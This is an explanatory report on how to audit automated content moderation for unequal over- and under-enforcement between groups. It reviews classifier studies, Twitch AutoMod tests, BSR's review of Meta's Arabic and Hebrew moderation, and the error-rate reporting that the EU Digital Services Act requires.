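# Auditing automated content moderation for unequal enforcement between groups under platform regulation

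## What is a group-level audit of content moderation?

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts that break the law or a platform's own rules. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes or prepares many of the decisions. It sometimes acts against posts that broke no rule and sometimes leaves up posts that did. A group-level audit reports how often each mistake happens separately for each group of people, for instance for posts about Muslims and posts about disabled people, instead of one figure for the whole platform.

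In Europe, whether anyone has to carry out such an audit depends mainly on the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The act defines content moderation broadly, to include both automated and human work. It covers removing a post, showing it to fewer people, cutting off the money it earns and suspending the author's account.

### One post on its way through the system

Suppose a Muslim woman posts that a stranger on the tram insulted her that morning because of her headscarf. She quotes the insult word for word and asks whether others have had trouble on the same line. The platform bans attacks on people for their religion, but her post is plainly not one.

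The platform can learn of the post from software that scans it when she uploads it or from another user's report. Scanning is largely the platform's choice, since Article 8 of the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. Article 16, however, requires hosting services to give anyone an easy electronic way to report content they consider illegal.

The system then judges the post. A conventional classifier gives it a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for hate speech, and the platform acts on every post that scores above a threshold it has chosen. A lower threshold catches more real attacks and also more posts like hers. A newer kind of system, the LLM moderator, is a large language model that reads the written policy together with the post and decides whether the post breaks it.

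If the platform decides against her, it may remove the post, reduce its reach or penalise her account. In each case, Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons that names the rule and discloses any use of automation in the decision. Platforms also submit these statements to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023 and describes in *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The database covers only removals and other restrictions, so it has no record of an attack that the software missed and the platform left up.

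A human moderator may look at the post before the platform acts, afterwards, or never. Human review is becoming less common. Hutchinson reported in June 2026 that AI already did half of the content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and that the company expected this share to grow by the end of the year (*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

The last step is the appeal. In Article 20, the European Parliament and Council gave users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and gave the same right to people who reported a post and saw the platform do nothing. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not leave it to automation alone. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days but cannot bind either side. Practice may fall short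 of these rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems were deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often more AI. This press report covers individual cases and doesn't show how common they are, but a fully automated appeal for users in the EU would be hard to reconcile with Article 20.

An auditor has to decide which point in this sequence to measure. If the platform restores the woman's post after nine days, an audit of final outcomes would count no error, even though the first decision was wrong and hardly anyone would still be looking for an answer about the tram line by then.

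### The two errors and the four rates

Over-enforcement, or a false positive, means acting against content that does not break the rule being applied. Under-enforcement, or a false negative, means failing to act against content that does break it. The rule can be a law or a clause in the platform's terms. Many lawful posts break the terms, so a moderation decision can only be an error relative to a stated rule. Someone must also judge, independently of the platform's decision, whether the post broke that rule. This judgement is the reference label.

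The table below sorts 1,000 invented posts, of which 100 break the rule.

| | Post breaks the rule (100) | Post does not break the rule (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform acts (125)** | Correct action: 80 | Over-enforcement: 45 |
| **Platform leaves the post alone (875)** | Under-enforcement: 20 | Correct inaction: 855 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
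|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of rule-abiding posts that the system acts against | 45 of 900 = 5% |
| False negative rate | Share of rule-breaking posts that the system leaves alone | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of the posts acted against that did break the rule | 80 of 125 = 64% |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking posts that the system acts against | 80 of 100 = 80% |

Recall is one minus the false negative rate. Prevalence, the share of all posts that break the rule, is 10% here. Some platforms count views instead of posts.

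The false positive rate and precision both depend on the 45 wrongful actions, but the false positive rate is calculated over all rule-abiding posts and precision over all posts the platform acted against. The platform in the example could therefore truthfully report that it left 95% of rule-abiding posts alone, even though a critic could also truthfully say that more than a third of the posts it acted against had broken no rule.

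Terminology varies among researchers. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) associate "over-moderation" with a high false positive rate and "under-moderation" with a high false negative rate.

### Whose group?

A post can involve a group in two ways. The targeted group is the one the post is about or aimed at, and the speaker group is the one its author belongs to.

The targeted group and the speaker group are sometimes the same. For example, a gay man might greet his friends online with a word that others have long used to insult gay men. This is a reclaimed slur, an insult that the group it targets now uses among its own members, often with affection. If the platform removes the greeting, it restricts the speech of a member of the targeted group.

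If a straight stranger uses the same word to insult him, the targeted group is the same, but the speaker is from outside it. Leaving this post up would again harm gay men, this time as the people under attack. A system that classifies posts by the word alone will treat both posts the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

Some posts have a speaker group but no targeted group. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers misjudged African-American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. A post about football written in that dialect can face a higher risk of removal even though it attacks nobody and mentions no group.

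An auditor can usually tell from a careful reading of a post which group it targets, but often cannot tell which group the speaker belongs to. Finding out may require collecting data about people's religion, health or sexual orientation, which European data protection law protects most strictly.

### What an average hides

Suppose the invented platform moderates 1,000 posts about group A and 1,000 about group B, and 100 posts in each set break the rule.

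| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of all decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about group A | 7% (63 of 900) | 2% (2 of 100) | 6.5% |
| Posts about group B | 3% (27 of 900) | 38% (38 of 100) | 6.5% |
| Both together | 5% (90 of 1,800) | 20% (40 of 200) | 6.5% |

The bottom row repeats the rates of the first example. It does not show that the platform removes harmless posts about group A more than twice as often as harmless posts about group B, or that it misses nearly two in five attacks on group B and hardly any on group A. Splitting the overall error rate by group would not reveal this either, because it is 6.5% for both. An audit therefore has to measure each kind of error separately for each group.

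Both errors can also affect the same group. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found both errors for LGBTQIA+ people, among other groups.

Companies tend to publish averages. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's newer AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the test result Meta gave in response in November 2026, that on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations. Both accounts may well be correct, because a system can do better than human reviewers overall but worse in Arabic, or on posts about one minority, and the quoted figures would not show it.

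### The Digital Services Act in outline

The Digital Services Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It covers companies that transmit, store or publish other people's content for users in the EU, wherever the company is based. Other laws define which content is illegal. Online platforms larger than a small enterprise must give reasons for their moderation decisions, hear appeals and publish a moderation report every year. The heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. The Commission's list of 6 November 2026 contains 28 such services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (which the Commission classes as a search engine) joined on 31 August. These three have until January 2027 to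 comply, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Very large services must publish their moderation reports every six months. Once a year they must assess their systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, and they must take reasonable measures against the risks they find. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers vetted by a national regulator access to internal data.

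The Commission alone enforces these additional duties. It shares supervision of very large services' other duties with the member state where the company has its main EU establishment, while national authorities supervise smaller platforms. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator as its lead regulator. Ireland's is the coordinator for 17 of the 28 services on the Commission's list, so it has a great deal of influence over which researchers see internal data. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. A fine can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. By early November 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, is about scam advertisements,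 but it has some bearing on unequal enforcement because the Commission objects to an inadequate risk assessment as well as weak countermeasures. Peers (2026), a law professor, noted in February that the case law had not yet settled whether individuals can sue very large platforms for breaching the Act.

### Requiring, permitting and saying nothing

A law requires a group-level audit if someone must produce error rates by group and breaks the law by failing to. It permits one if it gives someone the means, such as a right to see a platform's moderation records, and lets them decide whether to calculate anything by group. A law that does neither is silent, but it doesn't prohibit an audit. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, needed no special legal right to query services that are on sale to anyone. However, researchers without such a right can use only what is available from outside the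 platform, so they end up testing a classifier without the thresholds, human reviewers and appeals that a real platform puts around it.

Whether regulation requires a group-level audit or only permits one determines who pays for it and whether the results are comparable. If an audit is required, the platform or its auditor has to do the work, and a regulator can prescribe the same groups and method for every platform. If it is only permitted, figures will exist only for the platforms, groups and years that researchers found interesting and could get funding to study.

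Many provisions are hard to classify because they impose a general duty without specifying how to fulfil it. Article 14 obliges platforms to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to fundamental rights. Article 34 obliges very large platforms to assess negative effects on non-discrimination. Neither article mentions false positives or false negatives. Arguably, a platform that has never compared its errors between groups cannot have assessed discrimination diligently. But the legislators asked for error rates elsewhere in the Act, so they would arguably have asked for them here if they had wanted them.

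## Do automated moderators make more mistakes about some groups than others?

Almost every automated moderator that outside researchers have tested makes more mistakes about some groups than others, although the groups that fare worst differ between systems and even between test sets for the same system. The most detailed figures come from test posts that researchers sent to English-language classifiers in 2024 and early 2025. There is much less evidence about the decisions platforms make on real posts. It consists mainly of user surveys and one investigation inside Meta, and none of it gives an error rate for any group.

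### Early findings

The research began with identity terms, the ordinary words for groups of people. Researchers worried that classifiers had learned to treat words such as "gay" as a sign of abuse. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues published 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, that let a tester change only the identity word and see whether a classifier's score changes. Classifiers can learn to associate identity terms with abuse because abusers name the people they attack. In HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 97% of the sentences containing one of a few common words for Muslims or Islam were labelled "hateful". A classifier trained on such sentences can label most of them correctly from that word alone.

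Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that dialect could have the same effect. Hate-speech labels correlated more strongly with features of African-American English than with features of what they called White-aligned English.

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, is a set of short tests that each check one ability, such as telling an attack from a post that quotes the attack to condemn it. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the results as showing that freely available models had biases concerning women, disabled people and immigrants, among others. Perspective, a commercial service, did better, sometimes flagging harmless posts about particular groups but showing no systematic bias against any of them. It too had trouble with reclaimed slurs and with posts that answer hate speech.

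These findings are dated, because the systems are five to eight years old and researchers have since published many methods for reducing such errors.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues examined whether moderation services available in 2024 still made the same mistakes as earlier systems. They tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw offers for free. Each service scores a text for categories such as "insult" or "identity attack" and lets the customer decide what score is high enough to act on. Perspective's customers include the *New York Times*, and in 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day.

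The test posts came from four public, labelled datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments and HateXplain short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that often only imply a stereotype. ToxiGen contains largely machine-written statements that demean a group without using slurs. Roughly half the posts in each test were hateful. The researchers ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July. A further experiment on the causes of the errors ran until 18 August.

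The first figure in each cell is the false positive rate, the second the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
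| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

Some of this spread reflects a trade-off between missing hateful posts and flagging harmless ones. Google's service missed only 2% of the hateful posts in Civil Comments, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. The choice of dataset matters about as much as the choice of service. In HateXplain, all five services flagged at least 40% of harmless posts, whereas in ToxiGen most errors were missed hateful posts. OpenAI's 33% false negative rate on ToxiGen looks doubtful, because the researchers also report an overall accuracy of 70% on the same test, which would imply a false negative rate of about 54%.

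To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues sorted the posts by targeted group: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. They give few error rates for each group. Their group table instead shows how well each service ranks hateful posts above harmless ones, with 100% being perfect and 50% no better than chance. On ToxiGen, Google's service scored 49% for posts about Jewish people and 41% for posts about disabled people, while OpenAI's scored 86% and 93%.

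The Jewish sample contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless posts. Google's service labeled 385 of the 400 toxic, so it was wrong about at least 185 of the harmless ones. A higher threshold would not have helped, because the service ranked these posts no better than chance and would have let through hateful and harmless posts at similar rates.

Across the services, over-enforcement mainly affected posts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Under-enforcement was worst for attacks on disabled, Asian and Latinx people, and all five services also did poorly at detecting veiled attacks on LGBTQIA+ people. But the order of the groups varied by service and dataset. The services were generally most accurate on posts about women, yet OpenAI's was least accurate on those posts in ToxiGen. Amazon's service ranked posts about LGBTQIA+ people more accurately than posts about any other group in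 HateXplain, but nearly the least accurately in ToxiGen.

A gap between two groups may also arise because posts about one of them are harder to judge. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues took nearly 35,000 sentences and changed only the identity word, much as Dixon and colleagues had proposed. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average compared with its heterosexual counterpart. However, words for Latinx people often scored lower than the corresponding words for white people, and "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 against 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that attacks on Latinx and Asian people are rare in the training data, so the services have learned to associate these words with harmless text. This would explain why they miss more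 attacks on these groups. There were too few sentences about disabled people to draw a conclusion.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the identity word itself causes some of the errors, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of which posts are hateful. The error rates do depend on the dataset's labels, and two of the researchers disagreed with some of those labels when they read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Depending on the service, they considered 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses harmless.

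Hartmann and colleagues call their results a snapshot and published their method so that others could repeat the tests. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a retest of the same five services, so the figures describe the 2024 products and may not hold for their successors.

### AutoMod on Twitch

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat next to the video. Its AutoMod tool holds suspect messages until the streamer or a human moderator approves or rejects them. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up streams that nobody else could see and sent about 107,000 comments from four datasets through the chat. This let them test AutoMod on the real platform without exposing anyone to the comments.

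At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly held back 16% of the harmless ones. It caught 41% of the hateful comments in DynaHate, a dataset written to challenge classifiers, but only 6% to 7% in two collections of veiled hate. The researchers also measured recall for each of AutoMod's four discrimination filters, using the three datasets that record the target.

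| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |

Shukla and colleagues say in their introduction that race, ethnicity and religion was the category AutoMod flagged least, but disability is lower in the combined results. Neither ranking should be given much weight, because AutoMod's recall for disability is the highest of the four categories in DynaHate and the lowest in ToxiGen. The combined figure for disability is so close to the ToxiGen figure that most of the disability posts probably came from ToxiGen. With a different mix of test posts, disability could have had the highest combined recall.

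The results for slurs are clearer. When the researchers took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group's name with a slur, AutoMod blocked all of them. Twitch also seems to run a separate list of banned words that stops some messages before AutoMod sees them. With AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion switched off, this list accounted for 37% of the attacks on Black people that Twitch still caught, but only 6% of those on Jews and 9% of those on Muslims. The researchers attribute the difference to one notorious slur.

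Twitch's rules explicitly allow sensitive words used in an empowering sense or as endearments if the intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases and had the language model GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, such as educational ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. This is a serious failure to follow Twitch's own policy, but the rates don't apply to ordinary chat, where most harmless messages contain no such phrase.

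AutoMod also seems to evaluate each message separately. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether or not the researchers mixed harmless ones among them. If so, it could not use the surrounding chat to identify a reclaimed slur as a greeting between friends.

### From test posts to live traffic

Hateful posts are far rarer on most platforms than in a test set where they make up half. This lowers precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, even if the two error rates stay the same. On Civil Comments, Perspective caught 79% of hateful comments and flagged 3.3% of harmless ones, so in a balanced test 96% of what it flagged was hateful. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 comments, of which 100 are hateful. At the same rates, Perspective would flag 79 hateful comments and 327 harmless ones, so four in five flagged comments would be harmless. With so many harmless comments,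 a slightly higher false positive rate for one group could mean many more wrongly flagged comments for that group.

Customers can also change the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, although it ranked hateful posts above harmless ones fairly well (83% on the scale described above). A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful posts.

Some of the datasets may also make a service look more accurate than it is. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments, the dataset on which Perspective scored 97%. Perspective scored between 70% and 83% on the other three. In every dataset, the label "hateful" reflects the annotators' definition, which may not match the rule of the platform that uses the service.

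The largest platforms are harder to audit because they mostly run their own systems, and outsiders cannot send those systems thousands of hateful posts without publishing them. Shukla and colleagues examined 43 large platforms and found only Twitch and Reddit suitable for a closed test with configurable moderation tools. For Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, researchers have had to ask users about their experiences with moderation or rely on what the company was willing to show them.

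### What users report

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) compares removals across groups of speakers. Its survey asked 909 social media users whether, in the past year, a platform had taken down a post or an account of theirs for reasons they disagreed with. Of the transgender respondents, 46% had lost a post in this way, compared with 26% of cisgender (non-transgender) respondents. So had 34% of conservatives and 25% of political moderates. Differences between racial groups were not statistically significant for posts, but they were for accounts, with 16% of Black respondents and 10% of white respondents having lost one.

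Users may disagree with removals that were correct, so the researchers asked people in these three groups to describe what they had lost, and analysed 207 replies. Conservatives were more likely than the others to describe misinformation, hate speech or nudity that the platform's rules banned. Transgender users more often described posts that platforms had removed as "adult" even though the posts followed the rules, and Black users described posts about racism and racial justice. If these descriptions are accurate, two groups can lose posts at similar rates even though far more of one group's removals are mistakes.

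That condition is quite uncertain, because Haimson and colleagues had only the users' own accounts and could not see the posts. They also decided which removals looked justified, and they say that they write from a social justice perspective. The replies do not separate automated moderation from human moderation. About 23% of those who had lost a post believed that another user acting as a moderator had removed it, and 14% did not know who had. A survey about removals also cannot detect under-enforcement.

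Smaller studies suggest that disabled users face similar problems. Lyu and colleagues (2024), cited by Shukla and colleagues, examine the disproportionate harm that moderation does to blind users. Heung and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, describe how wrongful removals of posts about disability lead people to censor themselves or withdraw from a platform.

Campaigners have published more recent reports. In *Appealing into a void*, Repro Uncensored says it documented 210 account removals and severe restrictions in 2025, up from 81 the year before. The group monitors organisations that work on abortion, sexual health, sex workers' rights and queer issues, many of them in the Netherlands, Belgium and the United Kingdom. These cases are worth a regulator's attention, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because the group does not say how many comparable accounts were not removed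 or restricted. Part of the increase may also be due to more organisations knowing where to report.

### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

Investigators have examined a large platform's internal data on this question once. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content was biased. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (2022) to carry it out. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, and studied individual cases and enforcement data.

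BSR found that Meta both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew, but over-enforcement per user was greater for Arabic content, and under-enforcement was probably greater for Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew. The Arabic classifiers were also probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who did not understand it well. Another error occurred when a contractor copied terms from a US sanctions list into a list of blocked hashtags, and Meta then hid #AlAqsa from search results. The term on the sanctions list referred to an armed group, but most people used the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest places in Islam.

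Wrongful removals also had a cumulative effect, because each one put a strike on the user's account. Strikes made the account less visible and stayed in place unless the user appealed. BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta had meant to disadvantage Palestinians. It attributed the unequal effect to neutral-looking policies and to American terrorism law, whose official lists of terrorist organisations consist disproportionately of groups that identify as Muslim.

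This is a weak measurement. BSR published no error rates, because it considered the data unfit for detailed disclosure, and it states that the report is not an audit. Errors per user are also not the same as a false positive rate. If Palestinians posted more about the fighting than Israelis did, they would have had more wrongful removals per person even if the system was equally accurate in both languages. BSR had no data on how much of the content in either language broke the rules, so it could not correct for this. Still, its account of the causes is specific, and much of it comes from Meta's own staff.

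In December 2025, Meta (2025) gave a final update on its response to the recommendations. Since November 2024, a new system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and sent them first to the reviewers most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gave no figures from before or after the change.

BSR had also found that Meta did not record which group a hateful post attacked, so the company could not say whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. BSR recommended that Meta track the prevalence of attacks on each protected group, and in 2022 Meta agreed to look into whether this was feasible. In the final update, Meta closed the matter with "no further action", citing limited resources and more urgent changes to its policies.

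## Must platforms publish their error rates by group?

The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to publish their moderation error rates separately for each group of people. Very large platforms must report how accurate their automated systems are in each official EU language. A 2024 European Commission reporting template also encourages platforms to describe how errors vary between demographic categories, but this is optional.

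### Three publication duties

Article 15 requires a yearly moderation report that consists mostly of counts, such as how many posts users reported and how many decisions the platform reversed on appeal. Only point (1)(e) concerns mistakes in general.

| Provision | What the company publishes | Breakdown of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(e) | Indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | None |
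| Article 42(2)(c), very large platforms only | The same indicators | By official EU language |
| Article 24(5), online platforms | Each statement of reasons, in the Commission's public database | None, because the database does not record errors |

Article 15(1)(e) covers only automated moderation, so it does not require a platform to report that its human reviewers make twice as many mistakes about one group as about another.

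### What the template demands

Each platform used to choose its own report format and its own definition of accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for moderation from 1 July 2025. Platforms must now report the accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right), precision and recall of their automated systems. They give each figure in total and separately for action on their own initiative, posts reported by users, and posts reported by "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority. Each classifier has its own rows, and very large platforms add rows for the EU's 24 official languages.

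The regulation gives no formula for any of the three figures. It also describes them as figures for "automatically removed content", which fits precision but not recall, because recall also depends on the rule-breaking posts that the system left up.

Platforms must explain in a free-text field how they calculated their figures. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the rules leave room for at least three approaches. A platform can have people re-check a sample of decisions, count every decision that wasn't overturned on appeal as accurate, or offer only a description in words. The appeals method takes the least work because the records already exist, but it lets a platform improve its reported accuracy by rejecting appeals. All three authors work at Meta, which is bound by the rules they criticise.

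The same free-text field contains the template's only reference to errors by group. "Where possible", platforms "should" describe how accuracy and error vary between "control groups, such as demographic categories or types of products". The field also lists false positive and false negative rates among the indicators a platform may describe. The Commission therefore considered both errors and demographic differences, but it made neither rate compulsory. A platform could meet the request with a description instead of figures, and could compare types of products instead of demographic groups. The whole field, including the methodology, should not exceed 5,000 characters.

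A regulator could still argue that, under this sentence, a company that already calculates error rates by group might have to explain why it left them out, because the regulation treats a report as incomplete if the platform omits part of a template without "a specific and objective reason". This reading would be hard to enforce while the text says "should". It would also favour companies that never measure the difference, since they could answer that a description was not possible. Meta could give that answer for targeted groups because it does not record which group a hateful post attacks.

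Elsewhere, the template records one targeted group of adults separately, which is women. It has a category for online violence against women, with its own line for illegal incitement to hatred against them. Hate speech against Muslims, Jews, Roma, disabled people or gay people goes into a single line for all protected characteristics. Platforms may add their own lines, so a platform could count attacks on Muslims separately.

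These categories apply only to counts of official orders, user reports and actions the platform took on its own initiative. The tables for accuracy and appeals have no category column. A reader can therefore learn how many posts a platform removed for inciting hatred against women, but not how many of those removals were wrong or how many it reversed.

### The first harmonised reports

Platforms published the first reports using the new template in February 2026, covering July to December 2025. In March the European Commission praised the template in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) for making it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The accuracy figures are much harder to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them for the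 eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The last column of the table below follows from the other three.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking content in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
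| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 60% |

Moderation software can be almost 100% accurate and still miss nearly half of all violations. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. At Facebook's rates, the software would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly act against about 22 harmless posts. It would make about 500 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy would round to 100%. All 480 missed posts could be attacks on the same minority, and none of the three figures would change.

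The last column shows that the platforms measured different things. For every 1,000 rule-breaking posts at X, its recall implies about 13.5 misses and its precision about 2 wrongful actions. X's accuracy implies that these 15.5 mistakes are 1.16% of all decisions, so the data would contain about 1,340 posts, of which 1,000 broke the rules. Three quarters of the posts behind X's figures would then be rule-breaking, compared with about one in a hundred of those behind YouTube's. Comparing X's high recall with YouTube's very low recall is therefore a poor way to judge which platform finds more of the attacks on its users.

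Snapchat's figures cannot all be correct if they cover the same posts. It reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged over several classifiers or used different data for each figure. This calculation assumes the textbook definitions, which the template does not require platforms to use.

Trujillo and colleagues pointed out that YouTube's recall is near zero for users' content and near perfect for advertisements. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms, and advised researchers not to compare platforms on these data without further checks. The yearly independent audit must also cover the published figures, but it did not prevent such inconsistencies from appearing in the first round.

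### What TikTok's 97.6% leaves out

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically and without human review. Social Media Today (2026) quotes the company's statement that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". If this precision figure holds for all 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong. The figure doesn't show whose videos these were, or whether videos about disability or Islam were more likely to be wrongly removed than videos about cooking.

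It is also unclear who confirmed the decisions. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for the last quarter of 2023 defined accuracy as the share of videos and advertisements for which the original decision "was upheld or maintained", and error as the share for which it was overturned. Accuracy under this definition was 98.6%, but a wrongful removal that nobody contested or re-examined counted as accurate. If TikTok has since switched to re-checking a sample, the newer figure of 97.6% is a better measurement, even though it is lower. If TikTok still relies on appeals, the newer figure partly reflects which users appeal.

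A more serious problem is that TikTok's recall, 93.8%, is exactly the share of removals that were automated. TikTok most likely divided its automated removals by all its removals, instead of by all the rule-breaking videos on the platform, which would leave out videos that neither software nor moderators caught. The accuracy figure supports this explanation, because the three figures are consistent only if they count almost no harmless videos that TikTok correctly left up, although such videos must make up most of the platform. If this explanation is right, TikTok has published no estimate of its under-enforcement, either for any group or for all users together.

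Platforms published the next reports in August 2026. TikTok reported around 104 million removals in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them automated (Social Media Today, 2026). TikTok also reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. As people review fewer decisions, it matters more that the company measures the software's mistakes well.

### Why language is a poor stand-in for group

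A breakdown by language can show that a platform's software works badly in Maltese or Latvian. But it measures differences between groups only where group and language largely coincide, as with Arabic and Hebrew in BSR's investigation of Meta. Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Kurdish and Romani are not official EU languages, so a platform can comply with Article 42(2)(c) without publishing any figures for the languages in which many of Europe's minorities write.

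Error rates by language can hide differences between groups, because members of minorities and the people who attack them also write in the majority's language. The figures for German combine posts by German Muslims, attacks on German Muslims and the far larger number of posts that have nothing to do with either. Hartmann and colleagues found a gap between sentences about Muslims and sentences about Christians, but all of those sentences were in English, so an overall figure for English would not show it. Nor would that figure show mistakes about African-American English.

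The Commission's instructions also leave out some content. If only the image in a post breaks the rules, as with a racist caricature without text, the platform must not count the post in its figures by language.

In the first round, few platforms supplied even this breakdown in full. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while LinkedIn covered 22 and X seven, though elsewhere they describe LinkedIn's figures as sorted by country. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Country figures are even less useful for this purpose because they also combine all the languages used in a country.

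### Davy's case against counts

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that the Act requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. Davy is at the Oxford Internet Institute and was a data scientist on the trust and safety team at Canva, a design company. He distinguishes operational metrics, which count what a platform did (such as the number of removals), from evaluation metrics, which require someone to judge whether it was right (such as precision, recall and prevalence).

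Meta reported that its actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so some of the additional removals were probably mistakes. Nobody outside Meta could calculate how many, because many people never appeal when a platform wrongly removes their post.

Davy adds that some groups are more willing to appeal than others, which is the most damaging point for a group-level audit. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts by members of each of two groups. If members of one group appeal half of those removals, members of the other appeal a tenth, and every appeal succeeds, the platform will record 500 mistakes for the first group and 100 for the second. An auditor who relied on appeals would conclude that the platform treats the second group far better.

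The problem was known before the Act. In 2019 an expert group commissioned by Facebook recommended that the company publish precision, recall and similar measures for both human and automated decisions. Facebook answered that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics. Davy objects that the company already used these metrics internally. He also traces the list of counts the Act requires to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which asked companies what they already published in voluntary reports. The items in that question closely resemble what the Act later made compulsory.

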